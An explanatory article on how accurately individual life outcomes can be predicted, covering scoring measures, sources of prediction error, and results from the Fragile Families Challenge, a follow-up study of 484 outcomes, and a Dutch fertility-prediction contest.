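# The limits of predicting what an individual person will do

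## How a prediction about one person is stated and scored

Landlords guess which applicants will pay the rent, judges guess which defendants will return for trial, and banks calculate the probability that a borrower will default. Sociologists, psychologists, economists and computer scientists increasingly study such predictions, using surveys, government registers, long interviews, records of past choices and brain scans. They want to know how accurate a prediction about one person can become when the predictor knows a great deal about that person, and what limits its accuracy.

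These fields score their predictions in different ways, and a figure like "85% accurate" can describe an excellent method or one that barely beats a guess, so this section explains the scoring first.

### Stating the prediction

Nobody can check "I knew she would quit". To make a checkable prediction about Maria, a member of a gym, the gym has to settle five things:

1. The features, meaning the facts about Maria that go into the prediction: her age, how far away she lives, how often she came up to the end of December.
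2. The outcome, meaning the later event or measurement to predict: how many times she comes in the first week of March.
3. The horizon, meaning the time between the last fact used and the outcome: here, about two months.
4. The training sample, meaning the people from whom the gym learns how features go with outcomes: say, 5,000 members whose visits in an earlier March it has on file.
5. The measure of accuracy, which the gym should choose before the results come in.

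The first four items follow *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks* (2023), for which Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues interviewed 40 families to find out why algorithms had failed to predict how their children would do at school. A small change to any item makes a different task. Yan and Rahal (2025) point out in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction* that it is easier to predict how somebody will vote at the next election than three elections from now. Predicting whether a woman will have a child is also a different problem from predicting when she will have one.

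A prediction method is scored on its predictions for many people. If it correctly predicts how many times Maria will go to the gym in March, that is weak evidence that the method is accurate, because one correct prediction could be luck. Any accuracy figure is an average over people, so it may overstate or understate how accurate the prediction for Maria is.

### Scoring it

For outcomes that are numbers, the usual measure in this literature is holdout R². "Holdout" means that the researchers compute it on people whom the model has not seen. The formula compares the method's squared errors with those of a very simple prediction, the average outcome in the training sample:

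R² = 1 − (sum of the method's squared errors) ÷ (sum of squared errors from predicting the training average)

Suppose four held-out members came 0, 2, 4 and 6 times, and the training average was 3. Predicting 3 for everybody gives squared errors of 9, 1, 1 and 9, a total of 20. A model that predicted 2, 3, 3 and 4 has squared errors of 4, 1, 1 and 4, a total of 10, so its R² is 1 − 10/20 = 0.5. A perfect model would get 1, a model that does only as well as the average gets 0, and a model that does worse than the average, as can happen on new people, gets less than 0.

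An R² of 0.5 means that the average squared error falls by half. But the typical error, which is the square root of that average, falls by only 29%, from 2.2 visits to 1.6 in Maria's example. At an R² of 0.2, the typical error falls by about 11%.

The share of predictions that are right is the natural score for yes/no outcomes, but it is misleading when the outcome is rare. Suppose 100 of 1,000 members cancel within the year. A model flags 80 people as likely to cancel, and 40 of them do. It has made 40 false alarms and missed 60 cancellations, so it is right about 900 of the 1,000 members, or 90%. Predicting that nobody will cancel is also right 90% of the time, even though it identifies none of the members who cancel.

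The F1 score is meant to catch this. It combines precision (how many flagged people were right: 40 of 80, or 0.5) with recall (how many true cases the model flagged: 40 of 100, or 0.4) by taking their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.5 × 0.4 ÷ 0.9 = 0.44

Flagging nobody now scores zero, but the score to beat is that of flagging everybody, which has perfect recall and a precision equal to the base rate. That gives an F1 of 0.18 here, and would give 0.67 if half of the members cancelled. An F1 score is therefore almost impossible to interpret without the base rate.

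A prediction method is compared with a baseline, a simple prediction that a better method must beat. Its skill is the share of the gap between the baseline's score and a perfect score that it closes, so the choice of baseline can greatly change the result. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, put 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, to 1,052 U.S. adults. Random guessing would have got 35% of the answers right, and always naming the most common answer to each question would have got 59.3%. A hypothetical method that scores 70% closes 35 of the 65 points between random guessing and a perfect score, a skill of 0.54. Measured against the most common answer, it closes 10.7 of 40.7 points, a skill of 0.26. The second figure is the relevant one for judging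 what the method captures about individuals, because the most common answer contains no information about any of them.

A model can be useful and still have a low R². For example, if 6% of members cancel in a given month, a model might correctly identify a tenth of the members as having a 30% risk of cancelling and the rest as having a risk of about 3%. The high-risk group is five times as likely to cancel as the average member, so a list of who is in it would help a manager with a limited budget for phone calls. But the model's R² is 0.11, and seven in ten of the people on the list will not cancel.

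The other mistake is to choose the best model and score it on the same data. If a thousand people each guess the results of 100 coin tosses, the best of them will get about 66 right, and will get about 50 right the next time. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. It is a serious problem in machine learning, where researchers try thousands of models. In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes*, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) trained up to 15,160 models for each outcome. To avoid the winner's curse, they split the data into three parts, using one to train the models, another to pick the best, and the third only to score the chosen model.

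### Where the error comes from

Even if the gym has done all of this properly, its predictions can still be poor for two different reasons, which a little algebra separates.

Take everybody who has the same features as Maria. A model that sees only those features has to give all of them the same prediction; call it f. Call their true average outcome m. For any one of these people, with outcome Y, the error splits into two pieces:

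Y − f = (Y − m) + (m − f)

Square both sides and average over the group. The squares of the two pieces remain, along with a cross term, 2(Y − m)(m − f). Within the group m − f is one fixed number, while Y − m averages to zero, because m is the average. So the cross term vanishes, and averaging over all groups (and over the luck of which training sample the gym happened to draw) leaves:

expected squared error = average of (Y − m)² + average of (m − f)²

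The (Y − m)² term is the irreducible error, which arises because people with identical recorded features have different outcomes. The (m − f)² term is the learning error, which arises because the model has not found the true average for people like these. For example, suppose the whole group is three members with 2, 3 and 7 visits, and the model predicts 5 for each. The true average is 4. The squared errors are 9, 4 and 4, or 5.67 on average. The irreducible part is (4 + 1 + 9)/3 = 4.67 and the learning part is (4 − 5)² = 1, which add up to 5.67. A perfect algorithm would predict 4 and still be off by 2, 1 and 3 visits.

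Lundberg and colleagues use this split to work out what different investments can buy.

| Change | Irreducible error | Learning error |
|---|---|---|
| More people in the training sample | No effect | Falls |
| A better algorithm | No effect | Falls |
| More features per person | Falls, if the new features matter | Can rise, unless the sample grows too |
| A different outcome or horizon | Changes | Changes |

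Collecting more data can mean adding people or adding features. More features make the groups of people with identical recorded features smaller and more alike, which helps prediction, but they also leave fewer examples of each group to learn from. Thirty yes/no features allow more than a billion combinations. Expert knowledge can narrow the search, though perhaps less than one would hope. Lundberg and colleagues imagine an expert who cuts a long list down to 1,000 features and allows only simple effects and interactions between pairs. The algorithm then has 500,500 quantities to estimate, while a survey that follows people for years typically includes a few thousand people.

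They list three reasons why people who look identical in the data still differ: something that mattered happened after the last feature was recorded, existed by then but was not measured, or was measured too coarsely.

### Is any of it irreducible?

Jiani Yan and Charles Rahal, demographic researchers at Oxford, object to the word "irreducible". They argue that whether error is irreducible always depends on the information someone holds. With other features, or better measurement of the same ones, part of the "irreducible" error would go away. They would rather divide error by its source, using two existing statistical terms. Aleatoric uncertainty is due to chance in the world, and epistemic uncertainty is due to missing knowledge. A coin about to be tossed is the standard example of aleatoric uncertainty. Once it has landed under somebody's hand, the uncertainty is epistemic, and lifting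 the hand removes it.

Yan and Rahal divide the gap between a prediction and the truth into three epistemic parts and one aleatoric part. The epistemic parts are errors that could in principle be fixed. The model may have the wrong form. The outcome may have been badly measured in the training data, so that the model learned to predict the wrong thing. Features may be missing or badly measured. The aleatoric part is the error that would remain if all three were fixed. Nobody can observe it directly, because nobody can tell whether all the epistemic error is gone. Yan and Rahal therefore conclude that nobody can say how close a method is to the predictive ceiling, the best accuracy any predictor could reach.

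The disagreement is smaller than the vocabulary suggests. Lundberg and colleagues say explicitly that irreducible error can fall if the task changes, and adding features changes the task. The objection does apply to the conclusion readers tend to draw from a low R², that people are unpredictable. A low R² from a survey shows only that the survey does not contain enough information to predict this outcome with the sample at hand.

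Yan and Rahal write that life trajectories "may be trivial to predict in the future", but their argument gives that claim no more support than its opposite, because nobody can know that the aleatoric part is small if nobody can measure it. They concede that some data may be impossible to collect and that some outcomes may be genuinely random.

I think most of the researchers involved would agree that the main difficulty is how to treat events that happen after the prediction. Maria breaks her ankle in February, and nothing the gym could have recorded by December would have shown that she would. Yan and Rahal open with Pierre-Simon Laplace's 1814 picture of an intellect that knows every force and position in nature, for which nothing would be uncertain. By that standard, the uncertainty about Maria's ankle is merely epistemic, meaning that it comes from missing information, but for the gym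 the injury might as well be random. For someone making an actual prediction, it is more useful to ask whether anyone could get the missing information before the date of the prediction, and how.

A common definition treats epistemic uncertainty as the part of uncertainty that more data removes. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, uses a toy case to prove that this definition fails. A hidden coin has already landed. In situation A, the outcomes are fresh coin tosses unrelated to the hidden coin, while in situation B, the outcome is the hidden coin's result. The task is to predict B from training data that all come from A. No amount of data from A helps, but a single observation of B removes the uncertainty. The uncertainty is epistemic, because somebody who knew the hidden coin's result would have none, yet more of the same data never reduces it.

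Young therefore proposes three classes of uncertainty: aleatoric uncertainty, epistemic uncertainty that more of the same data would remove, and epistemic uncertainty that only a different kind of data would remove. The gym has some of the third kind. If it has never changed its prices, a million more membership records at the old price might reveal nothing about whether Maria would stay if the fee doubled. The gym would learn more from a trial increase on a few hundred members. So adding people reduces the learning error in the table above only if their records cover the situation the gym wants to predict.

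The toy case is deliberately extreme. It shows that such uncertainty exists, but not how common it is in data about real people. Young also works out the in-between cases. If even a small share of the records comes from situation B, the uncertainty eventually shrinks as records are added, but a smaller share means more records are needed. When only one record in a thousand comes from situation B, a hundred records barely reduce the uncertainty.

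A popular way to estimate epistemic uncertainty is to train several models on the same data and measure how much they disagree. Young tested this by training groups of eight small neural networks on a noisy version of the toy case. During training, the measured disagreement fell from 0.231 to 0.00035 nats (a unit of information), while the true epistemic uncertainty stayed at 0.368. The networks came to make nearly the same predictions while still missing the same information, so agreement among models is weak evidence that any of them predicts a person correctly.

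### Why a person's own consistency is not the ceiling

If the ceiling on accuracy is unknowable, studies of survey answers can use test-retest agreement as a stand-in. This is how often people give the same answer when asked the same question twice. Park and colleagues asked their participants again after two weeks and found 79.5% agreement. This does not show that no predictor could do better than 79.5%, even if people seem to be the best predictors of their own answers.

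The conclusion is wrong, and a small model shows why. Suppose Maria has a usual answer to a yes/no question, and each time somebody asks, she gives it with probability q, independently of the other times. Her two answers agree if both are the usual one (probability q²) or if both are the unusual one (probability (1 − q)²). So:

agreement = q² + (1 − q)²

Setting this equal to 0.795 and solving gives q = (1 + √(2 × 0.795 − 1)) ÷ 2, or about 0.88. A predictor that always gave her usual answer would match her on about 88% of occasions. This is higher than the retest figure because the retest compares two noisy answers, while the predictor's answer is constant and only hers is noisy.

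Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) found the same thing by simulation in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*. They had two simulated annotators label items as yes or no by the same noisy rule, which amounts to one annotator labeling everything twice. Then they trained a simple model on 1,000 of the noisy labels. Over 100 runs, the annotators matched each other with an average F1 of 0.58, and the model matched the annotators with 0.67. When the model lacked a variable that mattered to the annotators, its advantage shrank and could reverse. Retest agreement is not an upper limit on a model's performance, but it is still informative, since runs with higher agreement also tended to have better models.

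The 88% figure assumes that people are equally inconsistent on every question. At the other extreme, they might always give the same answer to 59% of the questions and toss a coin on the remaining 41%. Agreement would still be 79.5%, but a predictor that knew their usual answers would also score only 79.5%. Real questions lie somewhere in between, so under this model such a predictor would score between 79.5% and 88%. More answer options barely change this range. With four options, and the unusual answers spread evenly across the other three, the top rises to about 89%.

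The two answers may not be independent either. If people remember what they said two weeks ago and repeat it, agreement overstates how settled their views are. If they really changed their minds in between, agreement understates how settled their views were, which is why *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) treats human retest figures as a lower bound on reliability. The 88% ceiling applies only to a predictor that knows the usual answer and nothing else. A predictor that also knew what had happened to Maria that morning might do better.

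### Reading a claim that "AI predicts people with X% accuracy"

- What was the outcome, and how far ahead? Ticking the same box on a questionnaire within the month is a much easier target than a divorce in six years.
- Did the score come from people the model had never seen, on data that nobody had used to pick the winning model?
- What would the most common answer have scored? If the claim only mentions chance, work out the skill against the better baseline.
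- If the event is rare, what are the precision, the recall and the base rate?
- Is the percentage raw, or a share of people's own test-retest agreement? The same set of digital twins (language models given data about one real person and asked to answer as that person would) comes out at 71.7% raw and about 87.7% of the retest benchmark in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026). The widely quoted 85% for interview-based simulations is also a share of this kind, as *Identity from the Outside* (2026) notes. On such a scale 100% is not perfection, and the 88% predictor above would score 111%.
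- Could the answer have been sitting in the features in other words? Park and colleagues removed test questions that overlapped with their interviews for exactly this reason.
- Did the training data include the situation in question, or only ordinary days?
- Over whom is the figure an average? A method can be right 80% of the time by being right about nearly everything for most people and about very little for the rest, and the person of interest may be one of the rest.

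## Predicting teenagers' lives from a survey that followed them from birth

Three linked studies have tested how well a survey can predict individual lives, all using data from the Future of Families and Child Wellbeing Study, an American survey called Fragile Families until 2023. The survey began with a random sample of births in large U.S. cities between 1998 and 2000. Its founders wanted to learn about families formed by unmarried parents, so they sampled births to unmarried mothers more heavily. Interviewers came back when the child was 1, 3, 5, 9 and 15. In the age-9 round, they questioned the mother, the father, the child, the child's teacher and the child's main caregiver, if that was someone else. They also tested the children's vocabulary and reading, measured their height and weight, and recorded what the home and neighborhood looked like.

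Social scientists have used these data in more than 1,700 publications. Experts chose questions whose answers they thought mattered for how children turn out, so if a survey can predict a teenager's life, this one should have a good chance.

### The Fragile Families Challenge

In 2017, before anyone outside the survey team could see the age-15 answers, the Princeton sociologists Matthew Salganik and Sara McLanahan and their colleagues held a competition to predict them. Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) describe it in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*. Each team got up to 12,942 facts about each of 4,242 families, covering the years from birth to age 9. For half of the families, it also got six outcomes at age 15 to learn from. The organizers held back the outcomes of the other half, using some to show the teams a running score and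 keeping those of 1,591 families secret until the end.

Computer scientists call this arrangement the common task method. All the teams use the same data and face the same test, so nobody can blame a poor overall result on one team's bad choices, and no team can get a good result by tuning its model to the test data. The organizers received 457 applications, and 160 teams submitted valid predictions. The task was a little easier than a true forecast, because the teams could learn from children who had already turned 15.

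*The unpredictability of life outcomes* (Salganik and Edin, 2024) lists the best score for each outcome. The last column of the table shows the share by which the best prediction reduces the typical error compared with guessing the average, calculated from the score using the square-root rule in the previous section.

| Outcome at age 15 | Best holdout R² | Cut in typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Material hardship (hunger, unpaid bills and the like) | 0.23 | 12% |
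| Grade point average (GPA) | 0.19 | 10% |
| Grit (the teenager's perseverance) | 0.06 | 3% |
| Eviction | 0.05 | 3% |
| Caregiver took part in job training | 0.05 | 3% |
| Caregiver lost a job | 0.03 | 2% |

Even these scores are slightly inflated, because the organizers used the same families to pick the best of 160 submissions and to score it.

The organizers also had an expert build a simple model that used only the mother's race or ethnicity, education and marital status at the child's birth, plus the outcome itself (or something close to it) at age 9. The best submissions did only somewhat better than this four-variable model, even though many of them were complex machine-learning models with thousands of variables available. Many other submissions did worse. The team that won on GPA, grit and job loss relied mainly on existing data-science techniques, according to Rigobon, Jahani and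 colleagues in *Winning Models for Grade Point Average, Grit, and Layoff*.

### What such a score means for one child

Suppose the winning model predicts that a nine-year-old girl will have a GPA of 3.1 at 15, on the survey's scale of 1 to 4. If grades at that age average 2.9 with a standard deviation of 0.7 (round numbers for illustration), an R² of 0.19 leaves a typical error of 0.7 × √0.81 = 0.63 points. If errors follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of the children with her prediction will end up between 2.5 and 3.7. Without a model, the range would be 2.2 to 3.6. The model moves the range up and narrows it a little, but the range still includes both middling and very good students.

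The model's predictions are also close together. If they are right on average, their standard deviation is 0.7 × √0.19 = 0.31, so two-thirds of children get a prediction between 2.6 and 3.2. Some children will have a GPA near 1.5, but the model will hardly ever predict one that low.

In the submissions that Salganik and colleagues analyzed, every team predicted many of the children accurately and missed the same few badly, usually children with unusually high or low grades. The pattern was even clearer for yes/no outcomes, where errors were large for the families who experienced the event and small for everyone else. If one family in twenty loses its home, a model that gives every family a 5% chance is nearly right about nineteen and badly wrong about the twentieth, which is the family a housing charity would want to find.

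The size of a prediction error depended strongly on the family and only weakly on the technique. The teams' predictions were also so similar that, for each outcome, the two most different submissions were closer to each other than the best submission was to the truth. Averaging submissions did not substantially improve accuracy.

The teams' agreement does not show that they had extracted everything the data contained. They all learned from the same 2,121 families, so they could have shared the same learning error, just as Young's neural networks agreed with one another while missing the same information. McLanahan also left the question open, telling Princeton SPIA (2020), the university's school of public and international affairs, that either luck plays a major role in people's lives or social scientists' theories leave out important variables.

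Salganik and colleagues suggest two possible answers, both awkward for a field that had already published more than 750 journal articles from these data. Researchers may understand children's development less well than they thought, or prediction may be the wrong test of understanding. For example, a researcher can carefully describe the gap in wealth between Black and white Americans without being able to predict any one person's wealth.

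### From six outcomes to 484

The organizers chose the six outcomes by hand, and might by chance have picked ones that were hard to predict. In a preprint dated October 2026, Cantrell and colleagues, including Salganik, therefore tried to predict nearly everything in the age-15 survey that made sense as a target. They started with all 1,616 variables, added 41 composite scales and two outcomes from the Challenge, and discarded 1,175, including several hundred questions that interviewers asked only some families. The remaining 484 include how often the teenager eats breakfast on school days and whether the interviewer found the home dark inside.

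For each outcome, a program ranked more than 15,000 features by how strongly they were associated with the outcome and gave between 1 and 50 of them to a model. It tried 17 kinds of model with many settings each, for a total of up to 15,160 models per outcome.

The median R² was 0.03. For 31% of the outcomes, the chosen model did no better than guessing the average.

The comparison with a simple model, a regression on one automatically chosen feature, was just as discouraging. Cantrell and colleagues define skill as the difference between the two R² values, not as the share of the remaining gap, which the previous section used. The median skill was 0.01, and only 0.06 among the most predictable tenth of outcomes, where the median R² was 0.35. The one-feature regression predicted better for 31% of outcomes (the match with the figure above is a coincidence). The program could have chosen this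 regression, but with so few families, the model that looks best during selection is often not the best on new families.

The automated procedure seems to have predicted about as well as the best Challenge entries. Five outcomes appear in both studies, and for all five the winning Challenge score lies within the 95% confidence interval of the automated procedure's score. The Challenge scores were slightly higher for four of them, perhaps because the teams had more families to learn from and because the organizers chose the winners by their scores on the test data.

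Some outcomes were far more predictable than the median. These are among the highest scorers:

| Outcome at age 15 | R², one feature | R², chosen model |
|---|---|---|
| Biological parents married to each other | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| Height | 0.33 | 0.62 |
| Body mass index | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Skin color, as rated by the interviewer | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| Household income | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Caregiver has ever smoked regularly | 0.37 | 0.47 |
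| Doctor has diagnosed the child with asthma | 0.45 | 0.46 |

Most of these change slowly, and a few can hardly change at all. For example, a caregiver who had smoked regularly by the time the child was 9 will still have done so when the child is 15. Much of the predictability in this table probably comes from this kind of persistence, and a single feature captures nearly all of it. For household income, the thousands of extra models did not improve the prediction.

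Cantrell and colleagues found modest differences in how predictable different types of outcome were. Outcomes that concerned only a parent had a median R² of 0.11, against 0.02 for outcomes that concerned only the teenager. This gap remained when the researchers compared only outcomes that had been measured in earlier interviews, or only outcomes that had not, such as a teenager's grade point average. So the fact that interviewers had already asked parents many of the same questions doesn't seem to fully explain it. Scales that combine several answers were also somewhat more predictable than other outcomes (a median of 0.06 against 0.02), presumably because the quirks of single answers partly cancel out. Scores still varied widely within each category, so the type of an outcome is a poor guide to how well anybody can predict it.

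### Height, or how to score well and learn nothing

Machine learning appeared to predict height very well. The chosen model had an R² of 0.62, compared with 0.33 for the benchmark. The difference, its skill, was 0.29, while the median skill across outcomes was 0.01. On the previous section's scale, the model closed 43% of the gap between the benchmark and perfect prediction.

Cantrell and colleagues then looked at the benchmark, which used only one feature, the child's sex. When they added the child's height percentile at age 9 by hand, the two features together reached 0.62, the same as the full procedure. It is common knowledge that boys are taller than girls at 15 and that tall children tend to become tall teenagers.

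The long list of results also includes the teenager's height as a growth-chart percentile, which already compares a child with others of the same age and sex, so sex doesn't help predict it. The one-feature benchmark reached 0.42 on this outcome and the chosen model 0.48, so the skill drops from 0.29 to 0.06 with the same teenagers and the same algorithm. The 0.29 came mostly from comparing the model with a benchmark that used the child's sex but not the child's earlier height.

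Someone judging a claim about a model's predictions can do the same by fitting a regression on the two or three facts a sensible person would have used, then checking how much better the model predicts than the regression.

### Asking the families what happened

None of this explains why a prediction goes wrong. To find out, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) interviewed families from the survey for *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, the study whose division of error the previous section used. They concentrated on GPA and used the errors of the best Challenge model to decide whom to visit.

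The researchers took families from the sealed part of the Challenge data in three cities and, within each city, sorted the children into thirds by predicted GPA. From each of the nine resulting groups, they picked the child whose GPA most exceeded the prediction and the child whose GPA fell furthest below it. They then split the remaining children in each group into thirds by the size and direction of the error and drew one at random from each third. This gave 45 families. Seven did not take part, and the researchers replaced two of them. They conducted 114 interviews with young people and their caregivers in the final 40 families.

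Two interviewers conducted each interview. The lead interviewer did not know the child's grades or the prediction, to avoid steering the family toward an explanation. The other knew both and asked follow-up questions at the end.

One of the young people, Bella (all names are pseudonyms), had parents who married soon after her birth and had steady jobs. Her mother remembered a friendly child who went to school and played. The model predicted a GPA of 3.06, but she reported 1.50. Her father had died unexpectedly after the age-9 interviews, her mother had become depressed, and Bella, left more or less without parents, began to struggle at school and later dropped out.

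Charles went through a much smaller disruption. He attended an online school and usually worked in the dining room, where his parents could see him. In the term for which the survey recorded his grades, he was working in the basement and often playing video games. He reported a GPA of 1.75, while his predicted GPA was 3.15. His mother then stopped letting him work in the basement, and he said he got As from then on.

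Lundberg and colleagues call such things consequential intervening events, one of the three sources of irreducible error from the previous section. No questionnaire at age 9, however long, could have included them.

Lola's case illustrates another source of error, unmeasured features. Her mother was involved in illegal activities when Lola was small, but an elderly neighbor got Lola ready for school each morning. Her grandparents provided an address that got her into a better school and later rebuilt their basement so that she and her mother could move in. The survey did not record this help well. Lola reported a GPA of 3.75, compared with a prediction of 3.04.

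The remaining source of error is coarse measurement. At age 9, Hennessey was asked how close she felt to her mother and chose the lowest of four options, "not very close". In the interview, she described a mother who ignored her when she needed help, fought with her physically and sometimes threw her out of the house. On this question, the model could not distinguish her from any other child who gave that answer. It predicted 2.71, and she reported 1.25.

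The four predictions lie between 2.71 and 3.15, while the actual grades run from 1.25 to 3.75, which is the bunching described above.

These stories are plausible, but they are weaker evidence than they seem. The families were explaining, years later, how things had turned out. Other children in the survey presumably lost a parent and kept their grades up, but nobody interviewed a comparison group of them. The researchers write only that such events "may have caused" the differences. Choosing children whose outcomes the model predicted worst also favors families with dramatic stories, although the sample includes some children whom the model predicted well. The interviews show how irreducible error can arise, but not how much of it comes from each source.

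If the survey had recorded Charles's average over all of high school, the bad term would have counted for less and the prediction would probably have been closer. This fits with the higher scores Cantrell and colleagues found for scales that combine several answers.

### Why a longer questionnaire might not help

McLanahan's other explanation, besides luck, was that theories were missing some important variables. The interviewers were in a good position to find such variables, but Lundberg and colleagues report that they found no small set of additional features that would have greatly improved the predictions. The interviewers found different things in each family. One boy had a wealthy family in another state who had mentored him since middle school. Another had a landlord who built a gym in the basement because the boy was keen on fitness.

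Even if the survey had asked about landlords, a model could learn how a helpful landlord affects a child's grades only from other children who had one, and there may be none among the 2,121 training families. In that case, recording the gym would only move error from one column of the previous section's table to the other.

With 12,942 features, no sample could cover more than a tiny fraction of the possible combinations. The model therefore has to rely on assumptions that most features do not matter, or matter only in simple ways, and some of those assumptions will be wrong. Yet the interviews suggest that accurate prediction needs even more features.

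Knowledge from outside the data could in principle solve this problem. Someone who hears about Lola's neighbor can guess that she was a good influence without seeing a thousand similar cases. Lundberg and colleagues see no evidence that experts have knowledge of this kind that is good enough to predict a life. The Challenge gives this view some support, since many of its teams had expertise in the subject and none predicted accurately. It could not show whether a system with much more general knowledge would do better, because the teams mostly used standard statistical tools.

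They do expect exceptions for outcomes that an earlier measurement of the same thing already predicts well, and for outcomes only a day or so away. The most predictable of the 484 outcomes, which include weight, income and marriage, fit the first expectation. Nobody has tested the second on these families, because six years passed between the last data used for prediction and the outcomes.

### How far the results carry

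The six-year gap is probably the most important limit on what practitioners can learn from these studies. Cantrell and colleagues point out that agencies using predictive models in social services often look only weeks or months ahead, which leaves less time for a father to die or a boy to move into the basement. A low R² over six years is therefore a poor guide to how well someone could predict next week from last week's information.

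The sample is also modest. The figures for the 484 outcomes come from 2,121 families, half of those available, and the models trained on about 1,700 at a time. Some outcomes had far less data. At most 500 families had the in-home observations, which may be why the outcomes that interviewers reported scored worst. Cantrell and colleagues have not yet used the other half of the families. They plan to finalize their procedure after peer review and then run it once on those families, so the published numbers may differ from the preprint's.

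All the children were born in large American cities around 2000, and many grew up in poor families. The lives of children elsewhere may be easier or harder to predict. The Challenge organizers also removed genetic and geographic data to protect the families' privacy, so no one has shown what those data would have added to the scores.

Cantrell and colleagues used methods of the kind found in standard software libraries. They did not try newer ones such as TabPFN, a model trained in advance on many different tables so that it can handle small ones, and they call its likely performance on their data an open question. A researcher who spent months on a single outcome might also predict it better than a procedure designed to run on hundreds of outcomes.

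Prediction was easier in this test than it would be in practice, because the training and test families belonged to the same generation and answered the same questions at the same time. An agency that trains a model on the teenagers of 2015 and applies it to those of 2026 is relying on the old patterns still holding. Cantrell and colleagues expect that their scores somewhat overstate how well their models would predict in that situation.

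Surveying more families would reduce the learning error, though with diminishing returns, and no survey is likely to follow a million children from birth. Governments already hold records on whole populations, but those records were not designed for studying how lives turn out. In a Dutch contest to predict births, predictions based on them were less accurate than predictions based on a small survey that had asked people whether they wanted children.

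## Predicting births from a whole country's records

The Dutch contest, PreFer (Predicting Fertility in the Netherlands), had two halves, one using survey data and the other using register data. The organizers' design paper, *Combining the Strengths of Dutch Survey and Register Data* (2024), contrasts "wide" survey data, which has many facts about few people, with "long" register data, which has records on nearly everybody. In both halves, teams had to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 at the end of 2020 would have a new child in 2021, 2022 or 2023. *Births are difficult to predict* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) reports the results.

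The survey half used the LISS panel, a representative sample of Dutch households that answers regular questionnaires on subjects such as health, work, religion, personality and whether the respondent wants children. The teams got more than 30,000 variables. Many people had left the panel, so the organizers knew the outcome for only 1,382 participants. They used 987 for training and 395 for scoring.

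The register data covered about 5.9 million people, with about 4 million used for training and more than a million for the final scoring. These government records cover addresses, marriages, education, jobs, income and benefits, in some cases since the mid-1990s, and link each person to relatives, colleagues, classmates and neighbors. They don't include what people want. The organizers left out medical records because they are sensitive.

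In 2024, 41 teams submitted 69 survey models and 12 teams submitted 11 register models. The methods ranged from logistic regression, a standard technique for yes/no outcomes, to a fine-tuned language model.

### How many births the models found

The same team won both halves. The table compares its models with two simple ones. One used demographics (age, sex, partnership, children and education), and the other used only people's stated intentions to have a child.

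| Model | F1 | Precision | Recall | Holdout R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey: best model | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Survey: stated intentions only | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.38 |
| Survey: demographic model | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.18 | 0.01 |
| Registers: best model | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.35 |
| Registers: demographic model | 0.19 | 0.49 | 0.12 | 0.15 |

Of every 1,000 people in the register test, about 150 had a child. The best register model predicted that about 175 would, of whom 96 did and 79 did not. It missed 54 people who had a child. Its predictions were correct for 87% of people, compared with 85% for predicting that nobody would have a child.

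The best survey model made far fewer false alarms. Of 1,000 people in its test, about 223 had a child. The model predicted that 162 people would have a child and was right about 147 of them, but it missed a third of the new parents.

The two F1 scores are not directly comparable, because births were more common in the survey test (22%) than in the register test (15%). If somebody reported a baby in 2021 and then left the survey panel, the organizers still knew the outcome, but they did not know it for people who left without reporting a baby, so people without a new child were underrepresented. Sivak and colleagues used the registers to fill in missing outcomes in the training data, then randomly removed new parents from the test data until births made up 15% there too. The survey model's F1 fell to 0.63, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.56 to 0.69 that includes the register model's 0.59.

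Scoring both models on the same people gives a fairer comparison. On the survey's test group, the register model had an average squared error of 0.12 and the survey model 0.09, a difference too large to put down to chance. The survey model may have had a small advantage because it was trained on data from the same panel. Even so, a model trained on fewer than 2,000 people predicted at least as well as one trained on 4 million.

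Much of the survey's advantage came from its questions about whether and when people wanted a child. Only 38% of the survey models beat the model that used these answers alone. When Sivak and colleagues removed the answers from the winning model, its F1 fell from 0.76 to 0.65. Using the remaining few dozen facts about a person's work, health, relationships and attitudes, it predicted births about as well as the intentions-only model, which scored 0.64.

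Sivak and colleagues note that the best models' F1 scores were three times as high as those of the demographic models. This overstates the improvement, because the demographic models flagged only people whose probability of having a child was above 50%, and few people's was. Several teams lowered the cutoff to raise their F1 score, one of them to 28%. Flagging everybody would have given an F1 of 0.26 on the registers and 0.36 on the survey, better than either demographic model. On holdout R², which does not depend on a cutoff, the best register model closed 24% of the gap between the demographic model and a perfect score, and the best survey model closed 24% of the gap between the intentions-only model and a perfect score.

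The register scores may also be slightly too high because of a data leak. Statistics Netherlands, which keeps the registers, identifies some unmarried couples by a child they have had together. A few people's records for 2020 may therefore have listed a partner only because of a baby born in early 2021. When Sivak and colleagues removed everyone who could have been affected, the best model's F1 fell only from 0.59 to 0.58, but another team's fell from 0.50 to 0.36.

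### More people and other algorithms

If learning error were the main problem, a model trained on millions of people should do much better than one trained on thousands.

Sivak and colleagues tested this by retraining the best register model on random subsets of the data. It scored 0.50 with a sample as small as the survey's and 0.59 with 4 million people, and most of that gain came from the first 100,000. The survey model's score leveled off after about 1,000 people, although they could test samples of no more than 1,688.

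These learning curves are for two particular models. The register model used about 100 hand-picked variables, and a model with thousands might need more people and benefit more from them. There is a hint of this in another experiment, in which Sivak and colleagues gave the survey model an extra feature, the register model's prediction for each person. When the register model used only variables that the survey also had, its predictions did not help if it had learned from 50,000 or 500,000 people, but they raised the survey model's F1 from 0.63 to 0.65 if it had learned from nearly all 4 million. F1 rose to 0.68 when the register model could use all its variables. But the test included fewer than 400 people, so differences of a few hundredths may be luck.

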